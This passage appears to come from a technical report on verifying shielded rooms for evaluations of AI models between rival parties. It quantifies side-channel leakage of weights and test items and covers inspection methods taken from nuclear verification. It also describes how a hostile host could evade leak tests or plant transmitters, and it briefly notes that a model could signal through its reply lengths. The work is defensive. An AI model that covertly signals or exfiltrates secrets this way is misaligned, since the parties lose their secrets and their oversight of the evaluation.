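At 50 Hz the springs transmit about 1/99 of the vibration, a reduction of 40 dB, but near 5 Hz they amplify it. The mounts also have to carry a rack that may weigh more than a tonne, and a rigid pipe or cable tray that touches both the rack and the building would bypass them. The last stretch of each pipe therefore has to be flexible, which adds a place where water could leak.

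A host could also tunnel under the room and drill into a server from below. MIRI suggests putting a sheet of tempered glass under each rack, because it shatters when someone drills into it.

Air ducts need bends to reduce the sound that escapes through them. MIRI estimates that each right-angle turn takes 15 to 25 dB off ultrasound, whose wavelength is under a centimetre. A 400 Hz fan tone has a wavelength of about 86 cm and passes round the same corner much more easily, so the duct also needs a sound-absorbing lining. The bends, the lining and the honeycomb that blocks radio waves all resist airflow, so the fans have to work harder.

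### Breaking the water column

MIRI proposes letting the cooling water fall through open air into a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure. Sound can't easily cross the gap, and guards can see that nobody has threaded a cable through the pipe. The stream has to break into drops before it lands, because an unbroken stream would still connect the water on both sides of the gap. The supply and return lines each need a gap.

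Grounding the water in the tank to the enclosure stops the electrical signal. MIRI also recommends grounding the metal pipes to the enclosure wall, preferably some distance from where the water is grounded. Sound can still travel along the pipe wall, so the builder should put a flexible plastic section inside the shield but use metal pipe where it passes through the shield.

The tank also smooths the water's temperature. With 1,000 litres of well-mixed water and a flow of two litres a second, it reduces a temperature swing that repeats every 20 seconds by a factor of about 160, from 7°C to less than 0.05°C. A change that lasts an hour passes through almost unaltered, and hiding it requires a dummy load that keeps the total power constant. The pumps should run at a fixed speed, because otherwise the host could infer the load from the flow rate.

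The drawbacks are a tonne of water in the room, extra pumps to return the water to the building, and air in the coolant, which encourages corrosion. Air alone can cool a small machine, which avoids these problems and is another reason to run the most secret tests on one.

### Masking sound and searching for transducers

*Acoustic cryptanalysis*, an early web page by Tromer and Shamir, suggests masking the signal with strong noise across a wide band of frequencies, but warns that people may find the noise unpleasant to work beside. That discomfort matters less in a sealed room. Loudspeakers can mask sound in the air, but masking vibration in the floor and pipes requires shakers. These should be on the building's side of the vibration mounts, so that the mounts weaken the rack's signal but not the noise.

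The masking needed depends on the secret. In a band 20 kHz wide, the signal must be about 15 dB below the noise at the host's sensor to keep leakage of a large model's weights within the example limit of 70 megabits over 24 hours. For the test owner's items, it must be about 64 dB below the noise to stay within 900 bits, and 74 dB below to stay within 90. Noise alone could protect the weights, but the test items also need the mounts, walls and water break. If a hidden transducer used a band 400 kHz wide, each of these figures would rise by about 13 dB.

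MIRI considers its method of listening during short pauses in the noise particularly effective for sound, because sound travels slowly. If a hidden sender is two metres from the guards' microphone, the silence takes about 6 milliseconds to reach the sender, and the sender's last sound takes another 6 to reach the microphone. Echoes aside, that gives the guards about 12 milliseconds of the signal even if the sender reacts instantly, compared with about 13 nanoseconds for radio.

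Inspection is the best defence against the fast channels in the table. MIRI points out that ultrasonic transducers have no legitimate use in an AI server, and that one designed to send signals through air is hard to hide because it has to be exposed to the air. A transducer that sends signals through metal can be inside a casing, so inspectors have to open the servers or X-ray them. This takes the hardware out of service, and the parties should do it before either side loads its secrets.

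## Testing a room that another party built

The guests need to measure the room themselves because they have little reason to trust a rival host's certificate for it. They need instruments the host will allow in and limits that neither side has to keep secret. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to confirm that sealed containers held weapons plutonium without learning anything about the weapons.

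### What warhead inspectors required

A detector good enough to identify weapons plutonium also reveals secrets about it. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), therefore put the detectors behind an information barrier. This is a set of equipment and procedures that processes secret measurements and shows the inspector only agreed answers. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three such answers, all yes or no: whether plutonium is present, whether its isotope ratio is below an agreed value, and whether its mass is above an agreed threshold.

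The barrier had to stop any electromagnetic signal from entering or leaving, and the designers could add other measures against infrared and sound. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) set similar requirements for an American demonstration and included the power wiring. Whiteson and MacArthur reasoned that nobody needs to send anything through the walls of the box, so it is simplest to block all transmission. Neither document gives the required attenuation in decibels.

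Geelhood's (2001) guidelines for checking such equipment require shielding to block signals in both directions. This also applies to an AI evaluation, because a host could use a radio pulse to tell hidden software when to start sending.

American and Russian experts wrote the specifications for the Trilateral system, called AVNG, and the Russian institute VNIIEF built it. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes a shielded room that held everything except the operator's panel, which was connected by optical fibre. Earlier US designs had used shielded boxes, and Smith and MacArthur call the room a novel approach in *AVNG* (2019). AVNG is a close precedent for a shielded room that one rival builds and another has to accept. But VNIIEF used unclassified plutonium reference material when it demonstrated the system to American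 observers in June 2009, so neither side had a secret at risk.

Britain and Norway reversed roles in an exercise reported by the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played an inspecting state without nuclear weapons. The teams field-tested two information barriers that they had designed together. Rivals preparing an evaluation could do something similar with little effort, with each side rehearsing as the other's host. The initiative's later working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), treats confidence in the verification process as a separate area of research from the barriers themselves.

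The most useful rule for someone accepting a room is to test the whole system after assembly. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2001) argue in *The Effects of Information Barrier Requirements on the Trilateral Initiative* that good components are not enough and that the final proof of the shielding has to come from this test. The results may also show that people need to stay out of an area around the system.

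### Pass marks that both sides can see

Nobody can measure the complete absence of a signal, so the parties need numerical limits. The two governments have to agree on public limits because neither can show its classified ones to a rival.

The list of things to measure is less secret. SSSCIP, the Ukrainian state service for information protection, publishes what its laboratory tests. Its *Radio, television, communication, telecommunication and related apparatus and equipment* lists electric and magnetic fields, voltages and currents that equipment induces in supply lines, and currents in grounding lines. Grounding lines are easy to overlook, but even a well-built shield has one. SSSCIP's *Electrical equipment and apparatus (means of technical information protection)* adds filter attenuation, sound and vibration.

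The parties can use the Shannon–Hartley theorem to calculate the pass marks from their leakage limits. If each owner divides its example limit for a 24-hour evaluation equally among four routes, each route may leak 17.5 megabits of a large model's weights, or 225 bits of the test. The table shows how far below the noise the signal must be at the host's sensor. The bandwidths are examples.

| Route | Bandwidth | To protect the weights | To protect the test items |
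|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1 MHz | 39 dB | 87 dB |
| Sound and vibration | 20 kHz | 22 dB | 70 dB |
| Power cable | 10 kHz | 18 dB | 67 dB |
| Magnetic field | 1 kHz | 8 dB | 57 dB |

A receiver can't readily measure a signal 87 dB below the noise. The parties can instead measure the rack's signal close up, where it is strong, then measure how much the room weakens a powerful test signal, and subtract the second figure from the first. If the rack's radio signal is 60 dB above the noise at one metre in the open, the wall and the distance beyond it must together weaken it by 147 dB to reach that level.

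Each government can still apply its classified limits in private and refuse to load its secrets if the room fails them. But if a government refuses a room that meets the public limits, the rival can infer that the classified limits are stricter. A government that expects this should ask for stricter public limits at the outset, without giving a reason.

### Drawings and the empty room

The guests first list every penetration shown on the drawings, then go round the shield and compare the list with what they find. According to the UK Government, the teams in the British–Norwegian exercise held a familiarisation visit six months before the inspection to see the facilities and negotiate what the inspection would cover. An early visit is even more useful for a shielded room, because the host may need time to move a pipe or strip a wall.

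The guests should search the room while it is empty. A non-linear junction detector sends out a radio signal and picks up the harmonics that semiconductors return, so it can find a hidden circuit even when the circuit is off. It misses a plain wire loop or an optical fibre, which contain no semiconductors. To find those, the guests need bare surfaces and samples cut from the walls and floor at places they choose on the day. MIRI suggests that standardised, portable parts are easier to check against a design than a building's structure is, which is another argument for the guests bringing their own enclosure.

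The guests also record the background radio, magnetic fields, supply current and sound with the rack absent. A later recording may show that something has changed. The host could try to hide a leak by adding noise outside the room during the tests and switching it off before the evaluation. The guests should therefore base their calculations on the noise of the best receiver a host could own, even if the background they measure is higher.

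### Measuring the shield with a known transmitter

Next, the guests place a transmitter inside, close the door and measure its signal outside. They also need a reference reading at the same distance with no wall in between:

SE = reference reading in dB − reading through the wall in dB

A US Navy manual on Integrated Publishing's website describes a test for magnetic fields. The testers first take a reference reading with a 12-inch loop and a probe placed 24 inches apart. They then hold the loop and probe on opposite sides of the shield, each 12 inches from it and in the same orientation as before.

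The equipment must detect a signal as weak as the pass mark implies. Suppose a one-watt transmitter at 1 GHz stands two metres from a receiver, both with simple antennas. With a receiver bandwidth of 1 kHz, the reference signal is about 125 dB above the receiver's noise, enough to verify 100 dB of shielding. With a bandwidth of 10 MHz, the margin is only 85 dB, so the test can't distinguish a 90 dB wall from a 120 dB wall.

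US military building contracts provide a ready-made procedure. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (Unified Facilities Guide Specifications, 2011) calls for a performance test plan, details of the testing agency's qualifications, and tests of whether the door sags and closes properly. At each test point, the tester turns the antenna to find the strongest signal and looks for the worst leak around door frames, joints, filters, pipes and ducts. The contractor must repair and retest any point that fails, and report the results of both tests. The specification also requires instruments calibrated within the past 12 months and a test report that names the witnesses and gives each instrument's serial number, the background level and the weakest signal the equipment could have measured.

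These procedures assume that the contractor is not trying to make the room leak. A hostile host that knew the test frequencies could cut a slit that leaks mainly at frequencies between them. The guests should therefore sweep the whole frequency range and add test points that they pick at random on the day of the test. For TEMPEST work, the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications already recommend sweeping an antenna continuously along the seams.

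The transmitter must leave the room before either owner loads a secret. Circuits reflect radio waves slightly differently as they switch, so reflections of a strong, steady signal could carry information about the rack's activity outside.

### Comparing traces with dummy secrets

The guests then repeat the measurements with the rack running at full load. Inductors in a power filter can become less effective at high current, and heat and vibration can open a seam. Running the rack also lets the parties check whether its emanations depend on the data it is processing, which tests with the transmitter can't show.

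Testers usually use test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), the comparison of fixed and random data that revealed leaking weights on the Jetson boards. They flag a leak at any instant where the absolute value of the t-statistic exceeds 4.5. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* used the same threshold to confirm that traces differed between words before training a recogniser.

An evaluation room needs two such tests. To test for leakage of the weights, the weight owner supplies a dummy model with the real architecture. Its random weights should cover the same range of values as the real ones, because the values affect how many bits flip. Loading a new model for every trace would take too long, so the testers change one layer at a time. In a model with 80 layers and 70 billion 8-bit weights, a layer is less than a gigabyte, so the accelerators can hold one fixed version of it and dozens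 of random ones. The items stay the same throughout the test.

For the test items, the dummy model stays the same while the rack processes either one fixed dummy item or a random one. All the items must have the same number of tokens, and so must all the replies. Otherwise the test will just detect differences in length, which are already known to leak. In both tests, the fixed and random runs should be interleaved in random order so that gradual warming of the rack doesn't make the two sets differ.

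The testers should start with a probe beside a chip, where |t| ought to exceed 4.5. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the set-up, and a pass outside the shield wouldn't show that the shield works. Once |t| exceeds 4.5 beside the chip, they can move the receiver to the places where the host could listen.

Noise alone pushes t beyond ±4.5 in about seven samples per million, so a flagged sample is not always a leak. The Raspberry Pi traces had about 11 million samples each, so roughly 76 samples would exceed the threshold even if nothing leaked. The testers should therefore run the experiment twice and count only the instants at which t exceeds the threshold in the same direction both times.

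Missing a real leak is more dangerous. If each set has n traces, the averages differ by d, and a single trace has noise σ, the expected result is

t = (d / σ) · √(n / 2)

With 10,000 traces in each set, the test has an even chance of detecting a difference equal to 6.4% of the noise. It would take a million traces in each set to have the same chance of detecting a difference a tenth as large, or 20 dB weaker. A rack may make a million passes during the real evaluation, so a short acceptance test can miss a leak that a patient host could use. To find weaker leaks, the guests can collect more traces, or run the test inside the shield, where the signal is stronger, and subtract the attenuation they measured with the transmitter.

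Even with enough traces, a pass doesn't prove that nothing leaks. The test covers only the antenna positions, frequencies and fixed values that the testers tried. Because it compares averages, it misses leaks that change only the spread of the readings. Repeating the calculation on the squared deviations from the average catches some of these leaks, but not all. The test also can't detect tampered software that doesn't leak until it handles real secrets.

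AVNG's designers had a similar problem, because they wanted to show inspectors that the system treated classified and unclassified plutonium alike. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes one mode that displayed all the system's data and another that showed only red and green lights. The computer that made the measurements received no information about which mode was in use, so it couldn't behave differently in the two modes.

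An evaluation can use this idea by keeping each side unsure which run is real. The weight owner has never seen the test, so it can't tell realistic dummy items from real ones. The weight owner should rehearse with an older working model of the same design, because random weights would produce nonsense and reveal that the run is a rehearsal. This doesn't stop a sender who signals in every run, but that sender risks detection in the rehearsals.

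### Sealing the room and testing it again

After the room passes, guards from both sides put tamper seals on the door, filters, service plate and removable panels, and photograph them. They test the room again just before the owners load their secrets, since the seal around the door can wear and someone may have loosened a panel without leaving a mark. For repeat tests, the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications recommend a radio sweep at one frequency, then magnetic probing of any new leak, followed by repair and another test if necessary.

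In a retest, the guests should measure the worst points from the first test and some new random ones. A reading that has changed by more than the measurement error needs an explanation even if it still meets the pass mark. If anyone has opened a sealed panel, the parties should repeat the full transmitter test.

### How many parts to check

Some parts are too numerous for inspectors to open them all. If a fraction p of a large batch is faulty and inspectors check n parts at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

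P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the parts is faulty, the chance that all n parts checked are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one faulty part is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 checks if 5% of the parts are faulty and 299 if 1% are.

Small batches need fewer checks. If three of 64 power filters (about 5%) are faulty, checking 40 finds at least one of them with 95% probability. But MIRI's formula also assumes that checking a faulty part always reveals the fault. If inspectors miss a well-hidden device half the time, checking 59 parts from a large batch in which 5% are faulty finds at least one only 78% of the time.

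Sampling works against careless workmanship, which tends to produce many faults, but a spy needs only one. If the host has planted a single transmitter among 1,000 parts, checking 59 of them has a 5.9% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require checking 950. The inspectors should therefore examine every door, filter, vent and pipe, and use sampling only for large numbers of identical parts in places where a single fault would do little harm. Measuring the whole room helps with the parts they don't inspect, because a faulty panel leaks whether or not it was sampled. However, a transmitter in an uninspected part will be missed if it is off during the measurements.

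### Instruments that neither side trusts

The host may suspect that the guests' receiver is really a recorder, and the guests may suspect that the host has altered its own receiver to read low. Random selection addresses both suspicions. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a version in which the host presents several supposedly identical copies of an instrument. The guests choose one at random to use and another to take home, where they have time to take it apart. If the second is sound and the two were identical, the first should be sound too.

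If the guests bring six receivers and the host picks one at random to use and another to take apart, the guests' best strategy is to tamper with three. They then have a 30% chance that the host uses a tampered receiver and dismantles a clean one. If the host dismantles all five spares, the guests' best strategy is to tamper with only one, which succeeds one time in six. Reducing that risk further requires more receivers.

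MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection works only if both sides know that nobody has altered either copy since the choice. They recommend building instruments from modules small enough to transport and cheap enough to duplicate, but not so small that guards lose track of them. For an evaluation room, a separate antenna, amplifier and digitiser would fit this advice better than one large analyser.

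Designing the instruments together also removes some suspicion, since both sides know what every part is for. MacArthur, in *Joint Development*, finds that this has significant advantages, especially at the design stage, but says it doesn't directly answer whether the system is working. To check that, each side needs its own signal source. Langner and colleagues describe an electronic pulse simulator that let an inspector test the equipment without relying on the host's reference material. In an evaluation room, each side could feed a weak signal of known strength into the other's receiver, without warning, and see whether the reading was right. Both sides should measure every point, and if their readings differ, they should use the worse one until they can explain the difference.

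The host may refuse to let guests into the rooms next to the shield. Under a similar restriction, the American observers at the AVNG demonstration followed the work by telephone from a conference room, then watched the full video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at particular moments and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. They also chose which sample came next. Guests could use the same method to direct a host's technician as he or she moved an antenna around a wall. The video would show where the antenna was but not whether the receiver was accurate, so the guests would still need to supply or test the receiver.

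### When the leak detector can record secrets

Receivers can record freely during rehearsals because the rack holds only dummy data. Once the rack holds the real secrets, a receiver inside the shield is better placed to intercept them than any eavesdropper outside. MIRI suggests putting sensors inside the shield to catch a hidden transmitter before the shield weakens its signal, but those sensors would also pick up emanations from the weights and test items. Whiteson and MacArthur addressed the equivalent nuclear problem by barring inspectors from bringing in uncontrolled radiation detectors, including the film badges that record a person's dose.

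AVNG's specification is a good model for a safer detector. It called for read-only memory for the software, memory that emptied when the power went off for the secret data, and no hard drives. Outputs could travel only one way. If anyone intruded while the system was in secure mode, a separate watchdog circuit cut the power.

A leak detector of this kind could have a single warning lamp. If the lamp can light at most once in 24 hours, and people outside learn only the five-minute window in which it lit, there are 289 possible outcomes, including no warning. The lamp can therefore reveal at most 8.2 bits. That is acceptable under a 900-bit limit but uses almost a tenth of a 90-bit limit, so a test owner with the stricter limit might prefer to learn only at the end whether the lamp lit. But the evaluation would then continue through a leak that the guards could have stopped.

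The lamp also doesn't show the guards what went wrong. Langner and colleagues report that two AVNG-style prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, and that the developers lost much time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest letting only the host read diagnostic codes through a one-way link. Under joint custody, both sides have secrets in the rack, so the parties should agree on a short list of codes that both may see. If the lamp lights, the guards should stop the run and wipe the secrets before anyone opens the detector.

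MIRI also recommends that inspectors conceal how sensitive their sensors are, so that a cheater can't tell which signals would go undetected. This conflicts with random selection, because a rival that takes a receiver apart can measure its sensitivity. In a jointly guarded room, the parties should give up this deterrent, because a receiver with undisclosed abilities might also record what it picks up.

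## Running the evaluation under each possible host

A room that passes its tests still leaks a little. What the host learns from this leakage depends on how the servers handle the test items and on what the host already knows about the model or the test. Rules for running the evaluation cost little compared with shielding, but some rules that protect the items expose the model's weights. The parties therefore need to agree on who hosts before they choose the rules.

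### Rules for the run

| Measure | Leak it reduces | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Using each item once | Averaging over many traces | Noisier scores, and a trained recogniser may need only one trace |
| Cap on repeats and total passes | The same, if items need several attempts | Has to include aborted runs |
| Secret random order | Matching traces to items, and grouping by subject | Needs a random source that neither side controls |
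| Fixed batch size | The number of items in progress | Needs filler items |
| Padded prompts and replies | Lengths | A longer run |
| Decoy items | The mix of subjects | A longer run and more traces of the weights |
| Jointly built software | Deliberate signalling by the program | Doesn't cover the model itself |
| Stop rule for anomalies | Leaks that begin during the run | Each stop can carry a few bits |

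Evaluators often run an item several times because a model's answers vary. The host can average ten traces of one item to gain up to 10 dB in signal-to-noise ratio, so the test owner needs a cap on repeats. The weight owner needs a cap on total passes, because the same weights process every item, so ten new items expose them as much as ten repeats.

The software should also erase everything the model retains from one item before starting the next. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied models that compress earlier text into a fixed-size block of numbers, called recurrent state. They gave a model on an Nvidia A100 the state left by comments from one of 60 fictional people, then had it process public text. From the card's total power draw alone, they estimated these people's ages with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3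 years for always guessing the median age. The measurement took 320 seconds of repeated runs per person, which the host can't get if each item runs once and is then erased from memory.

To keep the order of the test items secret, each side can supply a random number and let the software combine the two. A secret random order also limits what reply lengths reveal. A host that can distinguish 400 lengths could learn up to 8,600 bits from 1,000 replies if the order carried information, for example because the test owner had grouped the items by subject. In random order, the host learns only how many replies had each length, at most about 1,200 bits. If the software also pads every reply to one of four standard lengths, the maximum falls to 27 bits. These figures hold only if each reply depends solely on its own item. Tampered software that remembered earlier items could still send two bits with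 every reply, or 2,000 in all.

Padding every reply to one length would hide lengths completely, but if replies average 400 tokens and the longest allowed is 2,000, the run takes five times as long. The padding has to be real computation, since an idle chip is easy to recognise. Padding doesn't hide the content. Fu and colleagues used power traces from a small programmable chip, which followed the same schedule for everyone, to identify which of four private facts the model had read about a person. They were right for 51 of 64 people, against 16 expected from guessing.

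The leakage also reveals the batch size. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues found that passes took longer as the batch grew, and that the graphics card switched to a higher clock speed at 128 inputs. If the parties use batches of 64, they can add 24 filler items to a set of 1,000 to make 16 full batches.

The closest published proposal for decoys is *Beyond Wireless Security* (2026), which keeps a server busy by multiplying random matrices of the same size as the model's layers. It argues that an observer with only coarse measurements then can't tell real work from dummy work. A weight owner could train a recogniser to separate random matrices from text, so realistic questions make better decoys. These disguise the mix of subjects in the evaluation, but a host that could read every item would train its model on all of them, real and decoy.

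Nine decoys per item would also give the host ten times as many traces of the weights. If the test owner is the host and wrote the decoys, it knows those inputs as well. Any measure that lengthens the run also increases the attenuation needed, because the leakage limit covers the whole evaluation. A run ten times as long needs about 10 dB more attenuation to hold a deliberate sender to the same limit.

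The program that feeds the model controls the order, batching and padding of test items, so neither side should write it alone. Both can read the source code, compile it separately and check that the compiled programs match bit for bit. The program should be short, and nothing it does should depend on an item's content. These checks don't cover the model, because nobody can tell from its billions of weights whether it will vary its replies to send a signal.

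The parties should agree beforehand to stop the run if a seal breaks, the leak detector gives a warning, or the speed or power draw leaves the range seen in rehearsal. A host could abuse this rule by cutting the power after, say, 900 items, because restarting from the beginning would give it a second trace of all 900. A restarted run should therefore begin with the next unused item, and aborted passes should count towards the cap. Tampered software can send about 10 bits by crashing at a chosen item, so a test owner with a 90-bit limit can tolerate only a few crashes.

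### Masking and shuffling the calculations

The parties could also change the calculations so that the emanations depend less on the secrets. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists masking, circuits with balanced power use, random ordering and added noise.

Masking splits a secret number into random parts. To multiply a weight w by an input x, the chip picks a random number r and calculates

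w · x = w · (x − r) + w · r

With suitable arithmetic, x − r and r each look random on their own, so an eavesdropper who predicts bit flips from x finds no match in the readings from any single moment. They have to combine readings from two moments, which usually takes more traces.

The overhead of protection varies with the design. *MaskedNet* (2019), which masked part of a network in dedicated hardware, raised the time per input from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles. *BoMaNet* (2020) masked an entire network on a programmable chip, which added 3.5% to the time but took 5.9 times the circuit area. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) cites another protected design with an energy overhead of 5.5 times.

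Masking can still fail in practice. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a more compact design that passed tests against simple attacks with up to a million traces. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers later broke that kind of design through power leakage caused by heat.

Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip does the same multiplications in a different random order each time, so an eavesdropper doesn't know when it used a particular weight. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) calculates that spreading an operation over p positions multiplies the number of traces needed by p². But the shuffling routine can itself leak the order. *BlackJack* (2023) attributes this leak to the division step in a common shuffling algorithm.

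Puškáč and colleagues replaced that step and tested the result on a microcontroller running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Without protection, an attacker could recover a weight from a few hundred traces. With shuffling, 50,000 traces revealed only its sign. The protection added 4–10% to the computing time. The number of layers and neurons remained visible in the traces.

None of these experiments protected a large language model on a GPU. The parties can't add circuits to a finished GPU, and masking in software would at least double the multiplications in each protected layer. Shuffling may also do little against a distant antenna. The far-field receiver in *Kraken* blended more than a thousand clock ticks into each reading, so reordering operations within that time would barely change the recording. For a first joint evaluation, the parties would do better to focus on shielding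 and on limiting the number of known inputs.

### How 1,000 items compare with the published attack

If each of 1,000 items runs once and alone, the host gets 1,000 first-token traces, one for each pass in which the model reads an item. The far-field weight test in *Kraken* used 2 million traces, 2,000 times as many. With 60 dB of shielding, the shortfall grows to a factor of 2 billion.

Without the wall, the gap is narrower than it looks, because the published test used only 4,000 different inputs and repeated each one 500 times to average out noise. If the signal-to-noise ratio were 27 dB better, one recording could provide roughly as much information as 500 did in the test. Combining ten antennas could supply up to 10 dB of that, and moving them from one metre to 25 cm away could supply another 12 dB. Guards should be able to stop anyone from placing antennas that close, unless the host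 has hidden a sensor in the floor or the enclosure. With the full 27 dB improvement, the host would be short of inputs by only a factor of four.

If the test owner learned the replies, later tokens could supply those inputs. With 1,000-token replies, the run makes about a million passes, half the number in the published test. Tasks in which the model uses simulated tools carry a similar risk, because the test owner wrote the tools and may be able to work out much of the text they returned.

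The number of traces also doesn't show how much each one contains. As Horvath and colleagues note, the same weights multiply every token in a prompt, so an item of 150 tokens uses each weight in the first matrices 150 times, and 1,000 such items use it 150,000 times. A receiver fast enough to separate some of those uses could combine their signals.

The comparison supports capping the number of passes and banning the release of replies. It doesn't prove that 1,000 traces are safe, because the published test was a first attempt with one antenna and a narrow band. That count offers no assurance for the test items, because a recogniser trained in advance can work on a single trace.

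### If the test owner hosts

The test owner knows the inputs and wants the weights. Its best channel is radio, though fast changes in the supply current might also work. It can learn the architecture far more easily than the weights.

The weight owner should insist on at least these measures:

- a radio shield and power filters that it has tested itself
- inspection of the rack and any enclosure for hidden probes and transmitters
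- a cap on total passes
- a secret random order, with padding so that lengths don't give the order away
- release of the total score only, with the replies destroyed

The order matters because correlation analysis requires pairing each trace with the right input. There are about 2⁸⁵⁰⁰ ways to arrange 1,000 items, so a host that can't match traces to items by length or some other clue can't make useful predictions. The joint software can also reject duplicate items and long runs of one token, both of which might help an eavesdropper, without showing the weight owner any text. The weight owner can mix in its own questions, whose content the host doesn't know.

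For a large model, most of the remaining risk comes from hidden hardware, because passive leakage at published levels would probably reveal very little. A fine-tuning adapter on a public model is much more exposed to passive leakage.

### If the weight owner hosts

The weight owner has the model and wants the test items. It can train a recogniser on its own copy of the model before the evaluation. Lengths are easier to read than topics or words.

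Changing the wording around an item may not disguise it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* compared the model's hidden states for 50 words across 17 differently phrased prompts. On a scale where 1 means that two hidden states point in the same direction, the same word in different prompts scored 0.82 on average, and different words in different prompts scored 0.60. A recogniser trained on the host's own prompts might therefore work on prompts that were not in its training data.

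At a minimum, the test owner needs a shielded enclosure that it brought or tested, a steady or disconnected power supply, and vibration and cooling breaks. It should also use each item only once and run the items in fixed batches, with padding and in random order. Decoys are worth using here if the subjects are sensitive, since the extra traces of the weights they produce don't help a host that already has the weights. The test owner should also choose the servers at random from a larger batch on the day, so that the host can't train its recogniser on the exact machines.

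Even then, the test owner relies on attenuation that is hard to achieve and even harder to verify. The model may also signal through the lengths of its replies. An owner that can't accept losing even one item should use a single server on batteries or decline to run the test at this host's site.

### If a neutral party hosts

A neutral host starts with neither the test inputs nor the weights, but it can record everything and later pass the recordings to the test owner, who knows the inputs, or to the weight owner, who can train a recogniser. Each guest therefore has to plan as if its rival were the host, and the room has to meet the stricter limit on every leakage route.

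Most of the measures combine without trouble, but decoys can cause a problem. If the test owner writes the decoys and then obtains the recordings, it knows some of the inputs that produced them. The software can instead pick decoys at random from a large public pool that resembles the test, then erase the list of those it picked.

A neutral host still has an advantage because neither rival controls the building beforehand, so an attack needs the host's help or a break-in. But even with a promise to destroy recordings, the guests can't verify that nobody kept a recording.

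| | Test owner hosts | Weight owner hosts | Neutral party hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host knows | The inputs | The model | Neither, unless one side helps |
| Secret at risk | Weights and architecture | Test items | Both |
| Main channel | Radio from the chips | Lengths through radio and supply current, then words or topics | Any route, recorded for later |
| Minimum measures | Tested shield and filters, hardware inspection, cap on passes, secret order, sealed replies | Tested enclosure, flat or disconnected power, vibration and cooling breaks, padding, fixed batches, one use per item | Both sets, with decoys that neither side knows |
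| Remaining risk | Hidden transmitters, or loss of a small adapter | Loss of items from single traces, or signalling by the model | Transfer of recordings to one side |

The test owner is usually the better host when the secret model is large and the test will be reused. The test items stay on their owner's premises, and the weights are large enough that a well-built shielded room can keep their leakage within the limit. The weight owner may still refuse for other reasons, such as fear of seizure. If the secret is an adapter on a public model, the advantage of hosting with the test owner largely disappears, and a neutral site is more worth considering.

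### What recordings allow later

The guards can destroy the drives but not any recordings the host made outside the room. The receiver in *Kraken* took 4 million samples a second. At four bytes each, 24 hours of recording would fill 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The host can keep the recording indefinitely and analyse it again whenever someone publishes a better method.

Attack methods have improved quickly. On the same type of board, Horvath and colleagues cut the number of traces they needed from up to 3 million in *BarraCUDA* (2025) to about 10,000 in the best case in *Kraken* (2026). The comparison isn't exact because the two papers attacked different circuits. But much of the gain came from better predictions of the chip's activity, which would also work on traces recorded earlier.

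The far-field test already added up the activity of parallel calculations, but it didn't combine several moments. Near the chip, combining them cut the number of traces needed roughly 10 to 30 times. If that worked equally well from a metre away, which nobody has shown, the test would need about 70,000 to 200,000 traces. An unshielded run with a million passes would then give the host more than enough traces if it ever learned the replies. The parties should therefore never release the replies, even years later. The test owner should also consult the weight owner before publishing old items, because publishing them would give a neutral host the inputs it lacked.

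Defences can also fail after the evaluation. A countermeasure called MACPruning, published in 2025, randomly skips less important inputs so that traces no longer line up. By January 2026, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues had found that skipping an input changes the shape of the trace (*Double Strike*, 2026). They sorted the pieces of the traces and recovered 96% of the important weights among those they targeted. The experiment used a microcontroller and inputs the attacker chose, but the sorting took place after the recording, so someone who had stored suitable traces in 2025 could have attacked them later.

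The weight owner also keeps its model after the evaluation. It can wait until it knows which servers, software and batch size the parties used, then build an exact copy of that setup and train a recogniser to use on the old recordings.

Puškáč and colleagues argue that a newer model will probably replace a stolen one within months or a few years, although a government's model may stay sensitive for longer. But test items keep their value for as long as their owner uses them. If the weight owner hosted the evaluation, or a neutral host might pass the recordings to the weight owner, the test owner should retire the items after one use. If the test owner hosted on premises it controls, it can reuse the items with less risk.

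An owner that does reuse items has to add up the leakage from every run. At 90 bits per evaluation, ten evaluations use up a 900-bit limit. They also give the host ten traces of each item to average.

The test owner can detect a large leak by holding back some of the test items. It writes 1,000 items, picks 500 at random for the first evaluation and sets aside the rest. In a later evaluation, it runs all 1,000 and compares the model's scores on the two halves. If the model would normally get 60% right, a gap of more than about six percentage points is unlikely to be chance. A gap that size would take about 75 leaked items, so this check can't rule out a smaller leak.
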